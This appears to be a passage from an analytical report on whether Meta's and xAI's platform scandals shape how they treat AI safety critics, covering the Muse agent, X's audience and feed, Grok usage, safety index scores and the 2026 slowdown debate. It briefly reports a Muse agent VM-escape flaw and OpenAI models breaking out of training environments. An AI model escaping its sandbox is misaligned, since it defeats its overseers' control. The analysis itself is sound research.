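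Customers got the model before the full safety report, as they had with Grok 4. Meta published a card with its main risk ratings at launch, whereas xAI had published nothing for six weeks. Meta's framework requires a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows delay. The missing details matter most for biology, where Meta's decision to release the model depended on how well its safeguards worked.

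Meta most likely released the model before the full report because of competition. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that efforts to pace AI development fail if one developer does not take part, and describes Zuckerberg as an accelerationist. Meta wanted to show that it had caught up, and waiting for the full report would have delayed that, whatever it thought of its critics.

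### Was the Muse agent delayed for safety?

The Muse agent is a separate product that acts for its users. It can read their email and calendars, browse the web and use other accounts they connect. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026) explains that each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that also holds the user's data. Meta launched the agent on 8 September, and Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) described its design at length the same day so that users could judge how far to trust it.

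A week later, while distancing Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg said the company had delayed the agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). If true, this was a substantive step, since Meta gave up months in which the agent could have been in use and competing with other products.

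Internal posts confirm that Meta did urgent security work, but they don't confirm that it delayed the launch by months. In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reports that engineers had found ways for an agent to break out of its virtual machine. At least one of these could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive Meta databases, according to a source at the company and documents Koebler saw. Meta executives told staff that a push to strengthen the service had begun on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, and had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Some of the work therefore seems to have continued after the launch.

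Koebler's source felt that managers wanted quick fixes that would not delay the product, and called some of the protections "half-baked". The source also said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one anonymous employee's account, and last-minute security work is common before a large launch. Meta may also have postponed the agent earlier in the year, before anyone found these flaws. But the only evidence for a delay of several months is Zuckerberg's statement, and the best-documented part of the story suggests that Meta protected its launch date.

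Even a real delay would be weak evidence of how Meta responds to warnings of catastrophe. The flaws threatened users' private data, the subject of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the FTC order that followed it. Meta had strong legal and commercial reasons to fix them, and it now offers outside researchers $300,000 for finding a way out of the virtual machine. If past scandals had any influence, they probably made Meta more careful here.

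### Zuckerberg's August essay

In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Zuckerberg describes a balance of power as the foundation of AI safety. If a few institutions control superintelligence, he argues, everyone else must trust them to use it well, and history gives little reason to do so. He would instead give billions of people their own AI agents, with free versions for those who cannot pay.

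Zuckerberg accepts that superintelligence will bring unusually large dangers as well as benefits. But he finds it "surprising" that so many developers talk about doom, and does not see why anyone who expects AI to make most people irrelevant would hurry to build it. This is a fair question for rival companies, but it does not apply to academics and campaigners who give the same warnings without building AI.

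His argument is strongest on the risk of tyranny. A government or company with the only superintelligence could become extremely hard to resist, and some proposals for controlling AI would concentrate power. For biological weapons, his argument depends on whether defenders can use the same technology quickly enough. One group might need to succeed only once, while governments would have to detect the disease, make a vaccine and distribute it.

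Spreading AI widely also does not solve loss of control. A billion people's agents do not balance one another if they all run on the same faulty model. Zuckerberg could answer that different companies' models would check each other, but that requires at least some of them to be reliable. Meta would also keep considerable power under his plan, since it would run the agents on its own computers.

The essay is better evidence that Zuckerberg disagrees with critics than that he discounts their warnings. He gives reasons for rejecting a common view of the danger, and he had made a similar argument about concentrated power when defending Llama. His regret over the "20-year mistake" may have made him more willing to reject critics' account of a problem. But he could have written the same essay without ever having faced a scandal, and its philosophy suits Meta, which reaches billions of people and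 wants them to use its agents.

### Alexandr Wang's warning

Wang went further than Zuckerberg on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Wang wrote on X that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), he found it equally hard to imagine people controlling an intelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves.

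He called it lazy to treat such a future as inevitable and urged the industry to change course. When a podcaster asked politicians to stop AI companies from handing over control, Wang replied that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had rigorous processes. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for developers, including Meta, to use most of their computing power to serve people. In the reply Giella quotes, he did not mention any model that Meta had held back over the danger he described.

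Wang's statement is very different from LeCun's in 2023, and new leadership is the simplest explanation. In March 2025, before he joined Meta, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. The paper warned that developers could lose control of AI that improves itself. If critics persuaded him, they did so before he worked for Meta. Wang also linked his warning to the proof, which he thought might begin an era of AI that people were not prepared for. In the extended rule, such a belief would raise b without changing how much Meta feared criticism.

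As Meta's chief AI officer, Wang oversees its risk assessments, helps decide which threshold a model has reached, and can refuse to approve its release. He also leads the development of those models, so under the framework he judges his own laboratory's products. Zuckerberg can replace him if they disagree.

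## Whether platform audiences reward defiance

Alexandr Wang published his warning about superintelligence on X, which belongs to one of Meta's competitors. A company can therefore speak on a platform without owning it, but an owner may have extra advantages over its critics. The owner's audience may applaud when it refuses critics' demands. It can answer critics without going through the press and control what users see, and critics may have to make their case on the platform they are criticising. Researchers have good evidence on X's audience and feed, but nearly all of it concerns party politics, not AI safety. Any commercial reward for defiance should appear in Grok's usage figures, but these are ambiguous.

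### Who uses X

After Musk bought Twitter, its audience became more Republican. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults, of whom 21% used X. Counting independents who lean towards each party, 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used it. Two years earlier, 20% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats did.

The partisan balance among the people who post most changed even more. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared national election surveys of 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 one. When Twitter's users were weighted by how often they said they posted about politics, they favoured the Democrats by about 45 percentage points in 2020 and leaned slightly Republican by 2024. Democrats still visited X but posted far less. The method relies on self-reports and gives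 a lot of weight to a few very active users, but a swing of about 50 points is too large to dismiss. Musk's posts probably get a friendlier response than they would have in 2020, even if nobody has changed their mind about him, because many of the people who would have objected now post far less.

Republicans also came to like the platform more. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics* (2025), the share of Republican users who thought it was good for American democracy rose from 17% in 2021 to 58% in 2025, while the share of Democratic users who thought so fell from 47% to 17%. In an earlier Pew survey, 54% of Republicans who posted about politics on X said a major reason was that their views felt welcome there, compared with 33% of Democrats.

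The evidence does not show that users enjoy defiance for its own sake. In 2021, 61% of Republican users said banning users was a major problem, but by 2025 only 18% did. Musk had given them the looser moderation they wanted, so what advertisers saw as defiance was a concession to these users. They may not care whether xAI publishes a system card.

### What earns likes and shares

Posts about political opponents spread especially well. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word that referred to the other side, such as a politician's name, raised the odds of sharing by about 67% on average, with estimates ranging from 29% to 180% across eight sets of posts. On conservative outlets' Facebook pages, these words predicted laughing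 reactions even more strongly than angry ones, which suggests that their audiences enjoy the kind of mockery Musk posts.

The study is correlational, and posts that name an opponent are not always hostile. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets just announced that Trump had been impeached. The study also does not cover AI researchers, whom most users would not recognise as political enemies.

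Rewards can also change how people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. If a user who normally got 5 likes and shares per tweet got 10 for an outraged one, the researchers would expect that user to express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. They also ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in which participants repeatedly chose which of two political tweets to post on a simulated Twitter. Participants learned to choose outraged tweets when these earned more likes. However, the researchers had given them an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments are stronger evidence that people can learn to post outrage for likes than that they want to.

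Brady and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for political leaders, whose outraged posts can attract far more than double their usual response. Musk has a similar reach. But Brady and colleagues also found that users with a longer history of posting reacted less to recent feedback, and Musk had been posting for years before he bought the platform. He was already mocking the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2018, when he had a different audience, so X's users did not create his defiance, though they may encourage it.

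Supporters can also reward loyalty more than hostility. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, studied 62,118 Facebook posts from July 2024. Before the attempt on Trump's life, conservative posts that expressed solidarity got 36% more engagement than those that did not, and hostile posts got 43% more. Afterwards, solidarity posts got 53% more and hostile posts 20% more, although the fall for hostility was not statistically significant.

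A leader who seems to be under attack may gain from his supporters' sympathy. Musk's claim that advertisers were blackmailing him invited this reaction. A complaint about a missing safety report gives supporters much less to rally against, unless Musk can persuade them that the critics belong to a hostile political movement.

Online reactions are also a poor guide to how much people care. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote their posts, and found that observers consistently overestimated their outrage. An executive who judges opinion from replies could overestimate how strongly both his supporters and his critics feel.

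### Answering critics without the press

Musk had more than 200 million followers by the 2024 election, according to Graham and Andrejevic (2024). He can reply to a critic within minutes, without a journalist choosing which of his words to quote. His automatic insults to reporters are therefore less risky than they would be for an executive who needed the press to reach the public.

But replying directly can also make it easier to concede. xAI used X to apologise for Grok's antisemitic posts and to explain Grok 4's early faults. Zuckerberg also used his own platform, Facebook, to reply to Haugen's testimony, but his post was unapologetic.

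Owning a platform adds little to this advantage by itself, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also answer critics on X, as Wang did. An owner has an advantage over them only if it can show its replies to more people.

### Control of the feed

Musk seems to have used this power at least once. Graham and Andrejevic recount reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Biden outperformed his own. Musk appeared to confirm this with a joke picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

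In their own study, they looked for a second boost by comparing Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures from January to October 2024, before and after he endorsed Trump on 13 July.

| Measure | Musk's increase | Other accounts' increase | Musk's gain relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

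The last column divides one growth factor by the other (for views, 2.38 / 1.57 is about 1.52). Musk's relative gain was largest in views, which the feed influences most directly. This would be consistent with X showing his posts to more people who were not especially interested in them. But he endorsed Trump on the day of the assassination attempt, and the endorsement would have attracted readers even without a change to the algorithm. X limits researchers' access to its data, so Graham and Andrejevic could not check the algorithm.

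If X did boost Musk's posts, he cannot tell from his likes how much of the support is genuine. An owner who adjusts the feed in his own favour could overestimate how much audiences reward defiance, and refuse critics' demands for very little benefit.

The best evidence on how X's feed affects its users comes from a randomised experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited active American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed, and the researchers moved roughly half of these to the algorithmic feed.

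Those who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Moving off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

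The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. The drop in news posts may matter more for AI safety criticism, because heavy press coverage helped the boycotts King studied, and an algorithm that shows fewer news articles also shows fewer reports about missing safety tests.

Musk did not necessarily design the feed to do this. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. Their experiment also took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, mostly relied on participants to report whether they had used the assigned feed, and did not ask what they thought of Musk, X or Grok. More recently, however, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) found in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* that new accounts' default feeds also leaned right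 before the 2024 election.

Changing the order of posts can also affect how people feel about their political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users. Independent researchers moved hostile political posts up or down participants' feeds, which shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

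The gain in engagement may be less dependable than the political effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from X's algorithm to a chronological feed and found that it would increase engagement in about a third of months.

### Critics who post on X

Barak and Marks used X, which xAI owned, to criticise the release of Grok 4. About half the posts in an X user's timeline are recommendations from accounts the user does not follow, according to Ye and colleagues, so a critic's reach depends partly on what the company recommends. Suppose a researcher's post would reach 10,000 followers and another 10,000 people through recommendations. If X stopped recommending the post, it would lose half its readers without being deleted, and the researcher might never find out. The smaller audience would lower p, the chance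 of loss in the decision rule.

There is no evidence that X did this to Barak or Marks. It has acted more openly against others. In December 2022 it suspended several journalists who had covered an account that tracked Musk's private jet, then restored most of their accounts within days. Facebook arguably did something more serious when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, because this cut off the data they needed for their work.

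AI safety researchers are also harder to silence than most users. They have their own forums, and journalists follow them directly. Fortune reported the complaints about Grok 4 within days. Posting on X may even have helped the critics, because many people who work on AI read it.

### Grok's users before and after the image scandal

If audiences reward defiance, more people should use or pay for Grok when the company is publicly refusing its critics. We cannot test this with data from July 2025, because Grok's antisemitic posts and the launch of Grok 4 came a day apart. Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025) showed that a launch can cause a surge without any scandal, as happened in February 2025 after the release of a new version.

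The scandal over sexualised images is a better test because xAI launched no flagship model in those weeks. Blacker (2026) reports in *Gen AI Chatbots* that Grok's share of daily chatbot app users reached a record in January 2026. AIgazine (2026) cites Similarweb estimates that Grok's monthly users rose from about 47 million in December to just over 60 million. Grok also entered the App Store's ten most downloaded apps for the first time, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026).

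The growth did not last. Social Media Today reports that Grok's downloads had fallen steeply by April, based on AppMagic data published by The Wall Street Journal. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) found a similar decline in daily use, and the July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Grok had lost 28.2% of its daily American users since April.

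| Measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads (Similarweb) | 11 million | 16 million | – |
| Downloads (AppMagic) | – | Over 20 million | 8.3 million in April |
| Share of US daily chatbot app users (Apptopia) | 12% | 15.2% | 8.7% in June |
| World rank by daily app users (Similarweb) | – | 2nd | 5th in April |

The June share is not directly comparable because Apptopia had begun to include Meta AI. In its next edition, Apptopia put Meta AI's share that month at 15%. Excluding Meta AI, Grok's share would have been about 10.2% (8.7 / 0.85), still lower than before the scandal.

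The simplest explanation for January's rise in downloads is that people wanted to make undressing pictures, though Musk's defiance is another possible explanation. The Wall Street Journal linked the peak to the undressing trend, and X restricted the feature during the month. Musk kept defying the press after that, so if defiance alone had caused the rise, it should not have ended when X restricted the feature.

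Grok was also growing before the scandal. Apptopia (2026) found that its daily use worldwide rose 29% in the last quarter of 2025 and 56% in the first quarter of 2026. Big Technology connected Grok's growth with the chatbot's strategy on AI companions and adult content. Rivals without a similar scandal did well too. Gemini's share of daily US users roughly doubled, from 13% to 25%, between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

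Some of the increase was probably seasonal. Appfigures (2026) reported that combined downloads of the ten most popular apps rose 6% in January, which was also ChatGPT's biggest month ever. A 6% rise would have brought Grok's downloads to about 11.7 million, which would not explain roughly 4 million of the 16 million that Similarweb counted. The image feature, Grok's earlier momentum, free publicity and a reward for defiance could each account for some of them. Monthly totals cannot separate these causes. That would require asking new users why they installed the app, or comparing people who had seen Musk's jokes with similar people who had not.

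The later fall is just as hard to interpret. As casual users left, the proportion of frequent users rose, reaching 57% by June. Those frequent users may like Musk's defiance, or they may just find Grok useful. Growth in the whole chatbot market had also been slowing for months.

App figures also leave out people who use Grok inside X, where Musk's followers are most likely to find it. On the web, Grok had only 3.4% of AI chatbot traffic in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026).

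Subscriptions might be better evidence of loyalty because they cost money. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* estimates that the Grok app earned about $79 million after store fees in its first 12 months of charging users, nearly as much as ChatGPT had. But X restricted image generation to paying users during the scandal, so someone who subscribed that month may have wanted to generate images and not cared about Musk's quarrel with regulators.

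### What defiance cost elsewhere

X lost more than half its advertising revenue after Musk took over, but Tesla may have lost far more. Many of Tesla's customers were Democrats, who disliked the politics that X's most active users now rewarded. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and three other Yale economists compared monthly car registrations in American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters. They estimated that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars between October 2022 and April 2025, an increase of 67% to 83%. Other manufacturers sold more electric and hybrid cars because of those activities.

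The size of this estimate depends on how well the economists separated Musk's politics from other reasons buyers in Democratic counties might have turned away from Tesla. The company also had ageing models and stronger competitors. In the first quarter of 2025, when its worldwide deliveries fell 13%, it was switching its factories to a new version of the Model Y, its best-selling car. But Tesla warned investors that April that "changing political sentiment" could affect demand.

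A million lost sales at $40,000 a car come to $40 billion in revenue, about 500 times what the Grok app earned in its first year. Even a much smaller loss would far exceed any plausible reward from Grok, so if Musk gains anything from defiance, it is more likely to be attention, political influence or enjoyment than money.

Tesla's buyers were reacting to Musk's politics, though, after he spent more than $100 million supporting Trump and then led the new government's effort to cut spending and staff. A dispute over AI safety, such as a refusal to publish a system card, would not lose him a million car sales.

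It is also unclear whether the losses made him more careful. In April 2025, after Tesla reported a 71% fall in quarterly profit, he said he would spend much less time on government work, but his temporary appointment was due to end soon anyway. That November, although customers had punished him, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him that could be worth about $1 trillion.

### Meta's broader audience

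Meta would find it harder to please one political side without annoying a large part of its audience. Gottfried and Park found that 71% of American adults used Facebook and 50% used Instagram. About half visited Facebook daily, compared with only 10% for X. Daily Facebook visitors included 56% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats. Törnberg found that Facebook's political balance had changed little since 2020.

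Zuckerberg also lacks Musk's following. In another Pew survey, in early 2025, 42% of Americans viewed Musk favourably and 54% unfavourably, compared with 25% and 67% for Zuckerberg. Few people are likely to open Instagram more often because he has refused a critic. When Meta has defied critics, its intended audience has more often been officials and politicians, as when it rejected the EU code.

Meta's growth in 2026 is another reason not to read too much into Grok's, because a chatbot can evidently gain users during a scandal even when its owner is making concessions. The September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Meta AI had become the second most used chatbot app in the United States, gaining users in a month when most of its competitors lost them. In August Meta had lost its nuisance case in New Mexico and settled with most other states.

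Meta has used its control of the feed to promote its own image, though differently from Musk. In August 2021, Zuckerberg approved Project Amplify, which put positive stories about Facebook in users' news feeds, some of them written by the company. Facebook tested it in three American cities. The New York Times revealed the project in the same article that described Facebook's decision that year to apologise less. The company said the items were clearly labelled as coming from Facebook and that it had not changed how it ranked other posts.

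If that is accurate, Project Amplify was closer to advertising than to hiding criticism, though it still let the company reach users in a way its critics could not. The project also suggests that Facebook wanted ordinary users to think well of it, since it would have had little reason to show them reassuring stories if it expected them to enjoy its defiance.

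## Meta and xAI compared with each other and with other developers

Meta and xAI both own platforms with long records of scandal. If scandal teaches companies to ignore critics, experts should find both careless about AI. Experts graded both poorly in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers, but Meta scored 1.32 and xAI 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Despite xAI's lower score, Musk sounded more worried than Zuckerberg two months later, when he backed a call to slow down AI development and Zuckerberg rejected it.

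### How experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, above all from advanced AI. For each edition of the Index, the institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies, and outside experts use it to grade the companies. In summer 2026, seven experts considered 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

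Each expert grades only some of the domains and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a B is 3, an F is 0), averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. A difference of one full letter grade in one domain moves the overall score by about 0.17 points. Meta did better than xAI in five of the six domains. Both failed the sixth, existential safety, as did every other company except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

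The experts rely mostly on what companies publish, and the institute cannot verify the companies' claims. A company can therefore raise its grade by answering criticism with new documents alone, and it gets no credit for good work that it keeps private.

The institute also has its own interests. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that thinks such a ban unwise therefore loses credit for disagreeing with the institute that grades it.

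Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, was one of its outside advisers, and signed the 2023 letter it organised calling for a pause. xAI still received an F, which suggests that these links did not earn it lenient treatment.

Some experts counted platform scandals in the Index's AI grades. One called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited the New Mexico jury's verdict, which was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. Meta also lost credit on governance for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, probably the one with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive whom Meta stopped from promoting her memoir in 2025. The grades therefore partly reflect the scandals themselves, which creates some of the connection between past scandals and poor AI safety that the inoculation hypothesis is supposed to explain.

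### Four editions of the Index

| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

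xAI scored higher than Meta in the first three editions, so anyone making this comparison in 2025 would have called Musk's company the more careful of the two. Meta came last in 2024 with exactly the score that xAI received in 2026.

Meta has improved mostly in its documents. The Future of Life Institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks, but experts criticised the framework for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving the board no power over releases. The institute listed no recent progress for xAI and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

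xAI's fall may exaggerate how much its practices worsened. The institute sent out its survey on 20 April 2026, and xAI failed to answer for the first time since the Index began. Meta, which seems not to have answered the earlier surveys, did reply. The 2026 edition also added two indicators under current harms, on safety incidents and on military use. The indicator on incidents probably hurt xAI, because the experts condemned the sexualised images of children made with Grok. The military one may have mattered little, since the experts explicitly weighed military work only when they graded Anthropic.

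If the missing survey lowered xAI's grades for governance and information sharing by one full letter each, and the indicator on incidents lowered its grade for current harms by the same amount, these changes alone would reduce the overall score by 3 × 1/6, or 0.50. The actual fall was 0.52. These assumptions are generous to xAI, but they show that changes in what the experts could see and what the institute asked might explain most of the drop. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 over the same period, so swings of this size are not rare among the lower-ranked companies.

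Leaving the survey unanswered is consistent with discounting. A reward for defiance is a poor explanation, since almost nobody outside the field would notice the missing response. SpaceX was also preparing to list its shares that spring, and lawyers usually restrict what a company tells outsiders before a listing.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect several later events. For example, one expert gave xAI some credit for its risk thresholds, but xAI removed the numbers from its framework at the end of June.

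Companies without a history of platform scandals have also retreated from safety promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if a model became too dangerous. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's decision in April to replace "stop" with "develop with mitigations" therefore followed the industry, and Facebook's history isn't needed to explain it.

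### The argument over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days before, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's models had also broken out of their training environments that summer.

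*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises three steps that Amodei proposed. Leading developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and eventually governments would reach a global agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

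OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right': Musk and Altman back Anthropic CEO* that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Musk promised nothing on behalf of SpaceXAI.

Two days later President Trump called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea since. Altman returned to it on 29 September, the day after OpenAI halted a model's release over safety concerns, when he said that his company was pacing its progress.

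Zuckerberg replied to the proposal on 15 September without naming Anthropic. He wrote that every developer already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. ABC News reported that he cited "significant liability" as one reason. Another was that "[p]eople won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position that day, saying that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as [it] can".

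Zuckerberg's point about customers is reasonable for faults that customers notice. Users will soon abandon an agent that deletes their files. But customers have little reason to leave when a product harms somebody else. Grok's users asked for sexualised pictures and got them, and downloads rose, while the harm fell on the people in the photographs. The victims of a biological weapon made with a model's help might never have used that model. Customers also cannot object to a misaligned model that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise.

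Meta's history is a fair test of his point about liability. Lawsuits eventually made Meta pay for Instagram's effects on teenagers, but the settlement with the states came five years after Haugen's disclosures. Liability that arrives so late can still deter a company that plans ahead. It would do much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or one that left nobody able to sue.

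### Musk's long record of warnings

Musk was warning about AI before he owned a platform or an AI company. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The following year he helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared that Google would develop advanced AI carelessly. In 2017 he told American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. By the time he signed the 2023 letter, he had registered xAI as a company.

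Some of Musk's positions would have affected xAI. In 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks. Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which Meta refused to do. At least some of Musk's concern seems to be more than talk, but little of it is visible in xAI's grades. The table shows the leaders' September statements beside the July scores.

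| Company | Leader's position on a slowdown | Commitment made with it | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For | Outside evaluators with employee-level access | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | For | The same | 2.28 |
| Meta | Against | Most computing power to go to serving people | 1.32 |
| SpaceXAI | For | None | 0.65 |

Companies' statements and practices should be scored separately. Judged by their leaders' statements alone, SpaceXAI would rank alongside Anthropic, and Meta would rank last. Commitments are a better guide here, since the two companies that offered to admit evaluators also had the highest scores.

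Hypocrisy is one explanation for the gap between Musk's words and xAI's record, but a small change to the decision rule suggests another. The extended rule counted a company's belief that its critics are right. It should really count how far the company thinks it can reduce the danger by changing. Let b₁ be the chance of catastrophe if the company carries on and b₂ the chance if it changes. The company then acts when

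p × L + (b₁ − b₂) × H > C + R

Suppose Musk thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and that restraint by his company alone would lower it only to 19.9% because its rivals would continue. If H is 1,000, the benefit of acting alone is 1. If a precaution costs 10 and he expects no harm from criticism, he skips it. If a slowdown by every developer would cut the chance to 10%, the benefit is 100, and he should support it. Someone who reasons this way can sincerely call for collective restraint while doing very little on their own.

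This defence fails for precautions that require almost no effort, such as the short truthfulness instruction that xAI left out of Grok 4 Fast's prompt. It also wouldn't explain why Anthropic, which faces the same rivals, acted first.

Musk also had commercial reasons to agree with Amodei. Anthropic is a very large customer of SpaceX, and a slowdown usually helps whoever is behind. He agreed even though Amodei had, in an earlier essay, accused some AI companies of "disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children" and doubted that they would handle later dangers any better. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* describes this as a thinly veiled attack on Grok.

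### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and a group of AI executives agreed to a one-page voluntary accord. Zuckerberg was its main author, two weeks after he had rejected a coordinated slowdown. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the companies that signed as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

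Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Politico had confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting. All the sources were anonymous, and Meta declined to comment, but two newsrooms separately reached the same account.

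The accord calls for developers to have internal controls and independent audits, but it has no penalties or timetable. Zuckerberg said that companies' boards would review the auditors' reports, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei, who had just signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

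The institute had recommended in July that Meta arrange audits of its safety framework, and the accord includes a promise of audits. A company that had simply learned to discount its critics would not have written it. So far, though, the audits are only a promise, and the directors who would review them answer to Zuckerberg. He may have wanted to prevent something stricter. He believes that accepting blame invites further demands, and drafting the terms himself let him make a concession without accepting any.

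### Google, Mistral and DeepSeek

Google's platform history is much like Meta's. In 2017 large advertisers left YouTube after their adverts appeared beside extremist videos, and YouTube promised that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content in 2018. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges that YouTube had illegally collected children's data, and $391.5 million in 2022 to settle with 40 states over location tracking. Yet Google DeepMind scored 2.01, well above Meta.

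Mistral, a French developer, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, received the two lowest scores, though neither owns a social platform or has a comparable history. The table divides the companies at 2.0, the value of a C.

| | Score of 2.0 or more | Score below 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Large platform with years of scandal | Google DeepMind (2.01) | Meta (1.32), xAI (0.65) |
| No such platform | Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) | Z.ai (0.88), DeepSeek (0.47), Mistral (0.33) |

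The ninth company, Alibaba Cloud (0.87), is hard to classify because its parent runs large shopping sites whose scandals mostly concerned counterfeit goods and competition.

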